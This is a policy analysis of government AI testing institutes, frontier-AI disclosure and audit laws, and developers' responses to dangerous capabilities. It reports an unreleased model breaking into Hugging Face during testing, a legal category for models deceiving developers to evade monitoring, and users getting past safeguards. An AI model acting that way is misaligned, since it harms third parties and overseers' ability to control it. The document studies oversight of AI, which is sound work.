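The figures for AISI's yearly budget and technical staff come from the AI Security Institute itself, and the figure for the additional money comes from AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISSI's, while the Associated Press puts AISI's budget at about eight times CAISSI's. The two differ mainly because Transformer counts this year's half of the loan.

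Transformer also found that the documents accompanying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none that CAISI had found. This suggests that AISI's tests were more productive, though companies decide what goes into these documents, and CAISI may have reported some findings through classified channels.

AISI's weakness is that most frontier developers are American. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to ANI's *Build machines that serve us*, AISI wrote in a letter that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model. In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, but he named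 only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

AISI has since published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so it evidently did not lose access to that company's newest models for long. But the episode showed that AISI depends on decisions by the US government and AI companies in San Francisco, and money can't remove that dependence, even if it lets AISI hire better testers than the American centre.

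### The European Union and Japan

The EU's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers of these bodies. Under the AI Act, it can first require a developer to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through a software interface, or to its source code. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

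For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The office's remit is also broader than the American order's, because the systemic risks in the EU's code of practice for these models include both cyberattacks and CBRN weapons.

But the AI Act doesn't require the office to test any model before its release. The power applies to developers that put their models on the European market, and it is most useful for investigating models already available there. CAISSI and AISI can find a problem before anyone outside the company uses a model, but they can't compel the company to give them access. The AI Act also excludes AI systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so the office can't use it to inspect an army's targeting software.

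Ten other countries have set up organisations similar to AISI, often with British help, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Japan founded its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 as part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. The institute has no regulatory powers. That September it published guides to evaluating and red-teaming AI systems. These can help many Japanese companies that build products on existing models, but a government can't learn from a guide what a particular unreleased model can do.

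### The dispute over CAISSI's independence

*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, described a centre with little money, no permanent head and no recent publications. In April the White House removed the centre's first director of the year, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

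Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, the news site The Information had reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months before, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

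All of these sources are anonymous, but they include a White House official and former officials who spoke to a different news organisation, so the change is probably real. The critics fear that the White House might change or suppress findings on questions as serious as cyberattacks and biological weapons to suit the technology industry, but neither report gives an example of anyone altering a test result. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, objects that officials are making decisions that greatly affect the public without explaining them publicly.

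The argument for moving the centre closer to the White House is that it had little influence where it was. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was the reason for the change. Others told the Associated Press that the centre might gain prominence and perhaps money. Events in June support the argument. The centre appears to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government forced the company to withdraw it, yet Transformer found that the results had little effect on the decision, which presidential advisers and business leaders fought over among themselves. Whittlestone and Clark warned in 2021 that a measurement body could fail in this way, by never connecting with the people who make decisions.

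Britain's experience suggests that a testing body can be close to political power and stay credible. AISI sits inside a ministry, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. But AISI publishes many of its results, including conditions that favoured the models, so outsiders can compare ministers' claims with them. CAISSI is moving closer to the White House while publishing nothing, so nobody outside the government could tell if someone softened a finding. The halt in publication therefore threatens the centre's credibility more than the new reporting line does, and a president could end the halt without giving up any influence over policy.

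Funding also affects independence, because a centre that can't afford its own tests has to rely on the companies' tests. Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. Two trials a year on that scale would take up 38 per cent of CAISSI's $10 million and cover only part of one type of weapon.

A larger budget has support in both parties. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", partly because people with the necessary skills can earn much more in industry. The House science committee has unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that would give the centre a basis in law and $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks it needs about $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A basis in law would make it harder for a later administration to abolish the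 centre, but developers could still ignore its findings.

Some critics doubt that the centre has a clear purpose when the White House also encourages companies to hire outside evaluators. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology organisation, asked the Associated Press what role was left for government testing. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the centre. His argument is convincing for nuclear and much biological weapons work, because a private evaluator without classified knowledge may not recognise which of a model's answers would help someone build a weapon.

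### Should the NSA both set the standard and apply it?

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that Executive Order 14409 has the NSA's director both set the standard for covered frontier models and decide which models meet it. If the benchmark is flawed, no outside expert is in a position to notice.

The order concentrates power a little less than this suggests, since the Treasury and CISA help develop the benchmark and the director has to consult others before deciding. But all of them are inside the government, and several answer directly to the president. AISI's test of the Astra models had a setup error, which outsiders know about only because AISI published it. A similar error in a classified benchmark could go unnoticed for years while the NSA kept using the benchmark to classify models.

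Liu proposes that the Department of Defense bring in federally funded research and development centres as independent assessors. These are non-profit organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, that work for the government under long-term contracts. They have worked on AI and cybersecurity before, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because outsiders currently can't tell why one company gets early access to a powerful model and another doesn't.

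Liu acknowledges that the remedy would take time and money. She considers the cost manageable because the research centres already have secure buildings, trained staff and defence contracts. The delay may be harder to manage. If an assessor needed ten days to check the NSA's work, a 30-day review would have only 20 days left for everything else. The agencies could reduce this delay by having the assessor check the benchmark once, before anyone used it, and then check only a sample of the decisions.

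The proposal also gives less independence than it seems to, because the NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which funds the research centres that Liu names. The centres would have no reason to please OpenAI or Google, but they might hesitate to embarrass the department, their main customer. Even so, having a second team with the right clearances makes finding a technical error far more likely, which matters most for a test that the public will never see.

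### The Super Intelligence Force and bills for mandatory testing

On 4 October 2026, President Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force coordinates federal AI policy and has 120 days, until early 2027, to report on risks, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. At its first meeting, it commissioned the president's council of science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and control over models, according to the conservative site RedState (*Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge*, 2026).

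Under its charter, the force will reportedly consider whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Democrats have criticised the force as no substitute for enforceable rules. So far it can only make recommendations, and it has not changed who tests models.

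Several members of Congress want to make testing compulsory. Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release and again after any substantial modification. The NSA would examine whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so the bill would close much of the gap that the executive order leaves. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying the model. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a developer could deploy the model anyway if the government missed its deadline.

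That exception protects companies from indefinite delay, but it would also let a dangerous model through if the NSA had too few testers. Liu's objection would also be stronger, because the same agency's judgement would become binding.

Other proposals would give the job to different people:

| Proposal | Who would test or check models |
|---|---|
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | The NSA, before release and after substantial changes |
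| SAFE AI Act (Senator Mark Warner) | A process led by NIST |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte) | Developers through ongoing assessments, with independent auditors |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers, with regular reviews by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes Warner's and Obernolte's bills, and the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes Anthropic's. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has also published principles that include a federal role in testing. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that a group of senators discussed a less direct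 approach in September, which would let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

On 4 December there was still no consensus on which of these ideas could become law, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Lawmakers also disagree about whether federal rules should override state rules. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but President Trump opposes measures that might slow the industry and can veto bills. Bills not passed by the end of the present Congress will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

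## What must developers disclose, and who checks it?

The largest AI developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a summary of their tests for those risks. They must also report serious incidents to a public authority, usually in confidence. The European Union and California have such rules in force, and New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. Nearly all this information comes from the companies themselves. Illinois is the first American state to require an independent audit, starting in 2028.

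### The four sets of rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The safety and security chapter of a July 2025 Code of Practice describes one accepted way to comply. Companies that don't sign the code must show the AI Office that they comply by other means. Meta declined to sign in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

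The three American laws share a template. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first and took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). The table draws on the texts of these laws, including New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its information on New York's penalties comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

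| | European Union | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of models with systemic risk, usually above 10^25 training operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | As in California | As in California |
| Weapons risk | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks and accidents; large cyberattacks | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, or a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage | As in California | As in California |
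| What the public gets | Summaries of the safety framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments with each new model | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report |
| What only an authority gets | Full frameworks, model reports and incident reports | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | As in California | As in California |
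| Which authority | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; attorney general for incident reports |
| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
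| Highest penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, most of the Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but the requirements for a safety framework and an audit begin a year later.

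The largest difference is in the penalties. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum European penalty would be 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The state's attorney general could allege several violations at once, but the penalties for ten would still be less than the developer's revenue for one day.

The revenue threshold leaves a gap too. A start-up that trains a very large model but earns little revenue has to report incidents and publish basic facts such as the release date and intended uses, but not a safety framework or summaries of its risk assessments. In California and Illinois, the penalties for failing to report an incident apply only to large developers, so a start-up could ignore that duty without risking a fine under these laws.

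The states also define weapons risk narrowly. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital's network, the cyber clause doesn't apply, because a human is overseeing the model. The definition also omits conventional weapons, so it wouldn't cover the group in Yemen that used Claude to write rocket guidance software. All three laws exclude lawful activity of the federal government, and SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The public therefore learns very little from these laws about AI in American weapons.

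Large developers must also send the state summaries of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In New York and Illinois, the authority must approve any schedule other than quarterly. The summaries are useful because officials can learn from them about a powerful model that only employees use, which a report published at release would not cover.

### An imagined incident

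Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, a large developer confirms that a user got past its safeguards and obtained expert help from its model towards making a chemical weapon. The developer closes the user's account. As far as it knows, nobody has been hurt.

On a plain reading, none of the three state laws requires an incident report at this point. They define a "critical safety incident" as one of these events:

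- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

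Help with a weapon that nobody has used fits none of these. The 24-hour rule doesn't clearly cover it either, because that rule applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. One could argue that legislators who wrote about imminent risk must have wanted reports before anyone was hurt. A cautious company would call the police anyway, which these laws allow, but a company that wanted to stay silent would have a reasonable legal argument.

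The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also requires actual harm. But a developer that has signed the Code of Practice must update its model report if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, and the code mentions near misses as one such reason. The AI Office would therefore learn about a near miss, though possibly much later than from an incident report.

The public would probably learn nothing, because the state laws require a new transparency report only when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the company could face a penalty if it kept claiming that its safeguards had stopped every such request.

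Now suppose that the user had already released the chemical, killing three people and seriously injuring sixty, and that the developer learns on 1 March that its model had helped him. This meets the definition. The company would have these deadlines:

| Deadline | Who has to be told |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 2 March, 9 a.m. | The police or another suitable authority, if more people are in imminent danger |
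| Thursday, 4 March, 9 a.m. | New York's new office, and the emergency management agency and attorney general in Illinois |
| Thursday, 11 March | The EU's AI Office, if the model is on the European market, because the code allows ten days after a death |
| Tuesday, 16 March | California's Office of Emergency Services |

The first report can be brief. Illinois asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement". A company can add more later. New York's office can share the report with other government bodies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Federal officials could therefore have it 12 days before California's deadline.

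News coverage of the attack might not mention the model's part in it. All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. They promise only yearly reports of anonymised, aggregated information, and the first after the attack would be due in January 2028 in California and New York and by January 2029 in Illinois. Few companies train models this large, so an anonymised report might either reveal which company was involved or be too vague to be useful.

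A smaller attack would be harder to classify. If the chemical injured twelve people, the company could argue that no catastrophic risk had come about, because the laws define a catastrophic risk as one to more than fifty people. The state could reply that the attack endangered many more people and that luck kept the number of injuries down. The wording of the laws doesn't settle which reading is correct.

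The company might also claim that the model only repeated what anyone could find, since the laws exclude information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form. A chemist would have to check this by comparing the conversation with public sources, which is again a question of uplift. In New York and Illinois, the company would have to report within 72 hours of having enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, so it couldn't wait until it was certain.

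OpenAI's experience in July 2026 suggests that the gap exists in practice. Its unreleased model broke into Hugging Face during testing, but the attack caused no known deaths or injuries. SB 53 would have required a report only if the model's conduct had counted as deceiving OpenAI in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk, which lawyers could argue either way. It would be better to require reports of near misses too, at least where a model has given substantial help with a CBRN weapon. Airlines and regulators have long learned from near misses, and a confidential report would be a small burden on a developer compared with the value of the warning it could give.

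### Transparency and information hazards

An information hazard is true information whose publication could help someone cause harm. Suppose a developer reported that its model gave unusually good advice on one step in making a weapon. A regulator would want to know this, but an attacker would learn which model to use and what to ask. An accurate account of how a user got past a safeguard could also help attackers. Yet if a company publishes only its conclusion that the risk is acceptable, outsiders can't judge whether it tested properly.

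California's legislators made incident reports confidential because they found that the reports could contain information that might "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". Confidentiality lets a company be more candid with officials than with the public, but it works only if those officials have the expertise to understand the reports. An emergency management agency normally handles floods and fires, and it may not employ anyone who can assess a model's chemistry capabilities.

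Developers protect sensitive information in public documents mainly by redacting it. In all three states, a developer can remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. These conditions discourage careless or dishonest redaction. But the same rule covers both dangerous and commercially sensitive information, so a reader may be unable to tell whether the developer removed a laboratory protocol or an embarrassing result.

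Tiered access gives more detail to people with a better reason to have it. The public gets a summary, an auditor sees the full documents on the company's premises, and officials with security clearances handle anything classified. The United States has taken this furthest with its secret benchmark for cyber capabilities. In Illinois, auditors can see everything they reasonably need, but the law entitles the state's own officials only to the redacted audit report. Yet the same law keeps secret any unredacted audit reports in the state's possession, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some.

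A developer can also describe how it built a test without releasing the questions. Other specialists can then criticise the design, and future models can't learn the answers from the publication.

### What two system cards disclose

SB 53 lets a developer meet its publication duties with a system card, but the contents of these cards can vary. Of two cards from 2026, OpenAI's for GPT-6.2 includes the biology test built from unpublished experimental results, and Anthropic's for Claude Mythos Preview includes the trial in which biologists wrote plans with and without AI models.

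| | GPT-6.2 card | Claude Mythos Preview card |
|---|---|---|
| What the test measures | Whether the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support | How well biologists plan with AI models |
| Comparison with people who lack AI models | Not part of this test | Yes |
| What it says about misuse | Indirect evidence from scientific ability | More direct evidence, but only about written plans |

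Both companies disclosed something useful without publishing a dangerous protocol. Anthropic's comparison bears more directly on weapons risk because it estimates how much the models add, while OpenAI's test is better protected against memorised answers. An outsider could not use these details alone to repeat either test or work out which model would be more dangerous if misused.

The state laws won't make such cards much easier to compare. They require companies to summarize their risk assessments, the results and how far outside evaluators took part, but they let each company choose its tests. Illinois also requires these summaries to be machine-readable, which will make it easier to collect results from many cards, but readers still won't be able to meaningfully compare a score for predicting experiments with a score for writing plans.

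### What an audit in Illinois will check

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from documents companies write about themselves to independent verification. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York also considered audits but dropped them and whistleblower protections from the final RAISE Act.

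From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor will check whether the company has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. For example, if the company promised in its framework to run a chemistry test before each release, the auditor could look for the test records and ask who approved the release.

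The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the test was any good. The laws require each company to follow its own framework but let the company set the thresholds in it, so a company that promises little can pass the audit more easily. It can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SaferAI's low grades for the companies' frameworks suggest that this is a serious limitation, because many of the promises were too vague to check.

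Audits can still be useful because an auditor with access to internal records can tell whether a company ran the tests it described, which outsiders often can't do at present. Audits also give staff who want to follow the rules an argument against colleagues who want to skip a test before a deadline.

How much people can trust an audit depends on the auditor's pay, access and freedom to publish. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. These protections are sensible, but nothing in the law stops a developer from hiring a more agreeable auditor the following year, which could pressure an auditor with few possible clients to be lenient. A state could reduce this pressure by choosing the auditor itself and charging the developer, or by requiring contracts that last several years.

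The strongest part of the Illinois law is the access it gives auditors to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of public documents. The company may require them to read the documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. These restrictions protect dangerous information, but a ban on notes could make it hard for an auditor to compare hundreds of test records or defend a critical finding months later.

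The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The law gives auditors no right to release the report themselves, and the company can bind them to confidentiality. The public might therefore never learn that an auditor thought a redaction hid a serious failure. Legislators could let auditors add a short statement on whether each redaction was justified, which would reveal nothing dangerous.

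Employees provide another check, and they usually know about a problem long before an annual auditor arrives. California and Illinois protect staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. In the imagined incident, an employee who thought the company was hiding the chemical weapons case could go to the attorney general even if no incident report was due.

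### Who is qualified to audit?

Frontier AI auditing is a new business, and it requires people who understand both model testing and weapons. MultiState notes that Illinois's later start date gives the field about a year and a half to develop. California's Assembly Bill 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol in a public state register, where people could report misconduct by an auditor. The register would make it easier to find auditors and avoid bad ones, but SB 53 doesn't require an audit, so the register alone would not make frontier developers use it.

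The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would go further than Illinois. Large developers would undergo annual audits of whether they followed their frameworks. The very largest would also have to hire verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether their frameworks were good enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. The verifier requirement would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, according to amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter.

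Fathom (2026), an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, argues that competing verifiers could improve their methods faster than legislators could rewrite a law. The government could revoke the licence of any verifier that did poor work. The newsletter warns that only a few organisations would qualify, so developers would wait months for an assessment and small companies would suffer most. Both arguments have some merit, but competition could also encourage leniency, since developers would prefer the verifier most likely to approve their models. The threat of losing a licence would help deter leniency only if the Commerce Department checked some of the verifiers' work before something went wrong.

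### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

An annual audit reviews what a company has already done. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a laboratory, could see a model during training. Dario Amodei called for them in September 2026 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to them without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

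Embedded evaluators could close some of the gaps that annual audits leave. They might notice a company using an untested model internally, or hear from staff that a test had gone badly. But evaluators who work alongside the staff every day may also come to see things the company's way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, but they are government employees, so the plant's owner can't dismiss them. An AI company's promise to embed evaluators is hard to assess until the company says who can end the arrangement, which models are off limits, and whether the evaluators can warn the government without the company's permission.

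On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It includes Meta, which has no testing agreement with CAISSI.

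The accord is weaker than Illinois's law because no attorney general can fine a company for failing to appoint the auditor under it. It may still have some indirect legal effect, because a large developer that falsely claimed an external auditor had checked how it manages catastrophic risk could violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements. The accord could also help before 2028 by creating work for auditors whom Illinois will need later.

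### The developers' case for discretion

Developers have good reasons to want some discretion over what they disclose and how they are tested. Publishing a detailed description of their filters could help people get around them. Models have quickly outgrown earlier tests, so a fixed list of tests could become useless within a year. Staff may also write less frankly about a worrying result if they expect the company to publish what they write.

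These arguments are strongest against publishing everything and much weaker against confidential access. An auditor can read a full test report in confidence without exposing dangerous information to the public, and an official can receive a candid incident report without posting it online. The arguments also don't justify letting a company choose its auditor each year. The case for flexible tests is convincing, but a law could let methods change while still requiring developers to define their thresholds clearly enough for someone else to check.

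Companies also complain about having to satisfy several states at once. Levi and colleagues describe Illinois's law as part of an emerging patchwork. The burden seems modest for these laws, because their definitions match and one framework can serve all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model emerging. The remaining differences mostly concern audits, deadlines and where to file.

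### Enforcement and the federal challenge

Enforcement is at an early stage. The European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaching these duties only since August 2026, and New York and Illinois cannot enforce theirs before 2027. California's law has been in force for almost a year, and a summary due in January should give the first public indication of how many incidents companies have reported under it. In each of the three states, only the attorney general can sue, so enforcement will depend largely on how many specialists those offices have and how willing they are to take on some of the world's richest companies.

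A federal law could override the states before these questions have answers. The Senate rejected an earlier attempt 99 to 1 in July 2025, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules can override conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these measures and notes that none is a statute. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that the president has no authority to abolish state laws by himself.

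Congress does have that power. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published a draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. In return, large developers would have had independent audits every six months and faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The federal rules would have been stricter than Illinois's but would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

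The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. After the Democrats won both houses in November, Trahan began rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would also expand incident reporting, but that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

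It won't always be obvious which law is weaker. A federal rule might require better audits than Illinois does but allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours. If Congress compared the laws as a whole, Illinois could lose its faster deadline, so it would be safer to compare them duty by duty.

The states have already prepared for federal rules. California and New York can let a developer meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) also requires the developer to send the state a copy of each federal report when filing it. Illinois would accept a federal substitute for its whole law, but only if the substitute included independent audits at least as strict as its own.

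## What happens when a test finds a dangerous capability?

Usually the developer strengthens the model's safeguards and releases it anyway. In more serious cases, it limits who can use the model, postpones the release or stops training. In June 2026 the US government also forced a company to withdraw two models that customers were already using. These decisions usually followed tests that could no longer show a model was safe, and few followed proof that it was dangerous.

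### From stronger filters to halted training

The mildest response is to make the filters stricter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A user who gets past a classifier with a minor trick then usually gets answers only to requests within that margin. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, which led to more refusals of ordinary work.

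Vetted access restricts a capability to approved users, as trusted access programmes do in biology. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders. The time between stages lets early users report problems while few people can exploit them. A delay, by contrast, keeps all outside users waiting, including defenders.

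Withdrawal is harder on customers than delay because they have already built their work around the model, and it works only for hosted models.

Halting training holds back the next model as well. It also limits the damage a model can do while still inside the company, which restrictions on customers don't. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run ten days later.

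This order of severity is approximate. Customers may not notice a two-week pause in training, while a strict filter can block a virologist's legitimate work for months.

### Why developers act without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give dangerous help with biological weapons, so it released the model under the stricter protections it calls ASL-3, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). In July OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" in biology, also as a precaution. OpenAI had set out plans in June, as its models approached that threshold, for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts.

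A developer in this position can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm means adding safeguards to a harmless model, and a miss means releasing a dangerous model without them. The table uses invented numbers. Safeguards cost 5 units, a dangerous model without safeguards causes 1,000 units of harm on average, and safeguards prevent 80 per cent of that harm. The developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is dangerous.

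| Illustrative costs | Model is dangerous (10% chance) | Model is harmless (90% chance) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards | 205 | 5 (false alarm) | 25 |
| Don't add safeguards | 1,000 (miss) | 0 | 100 |

The model is probably harmless, yet adding safeguards costs a quarter as much on average. A response is worthwhile when:

chance that the model is dangerous > cost of the response / (harm × share of the harm it prevents)

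Safeguards that cost 5 units and prevented 80 per cent of a 1,000-unit harm would be worthwhile if the probability of that harm were above 5 / (1,000 × 0.8), or about 0.6 per cent. A delay that cost 200 units and prevented the same share of harm would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 25 per cent. This difference helps explain why developers add filters on weak evidence but rarely postpone a release for long.

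The result also depends on whose losses the developer counts. Most of the harm from a weapon would fall on people outside the company. If the developer expected to bear only 10 of the 1,000 units and ignored the rest, it would add safeguards only if it thought the model was more than 62.5 per cent likely to be dangerous. Laws that make developers pay for harm, or customers who leave after a scandal, bring that threshold closer to the one the developer would use if it counted everyone's losses.

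Nobody knows the real numbers for a biological weapon, so the calculation can't determine exactly when a company should act. It does show that lack of proof is a poor reason to do nothing if the precaution imposes little burden.

But precaution has a political disadvantage. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it had expected its thresholds to create agreement about the risks. Its models instead reached what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", where they passed the quick biology tests but nobody could show that the danger was high. This uncertain evidence could justify Anthropic's own safeguards, but it was a weak case for action by other companies and governments.

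### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to only a handful of organisations because it thought existing safeguards were not sufficient given the model's ability to attack computer systems. Less than three months later, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

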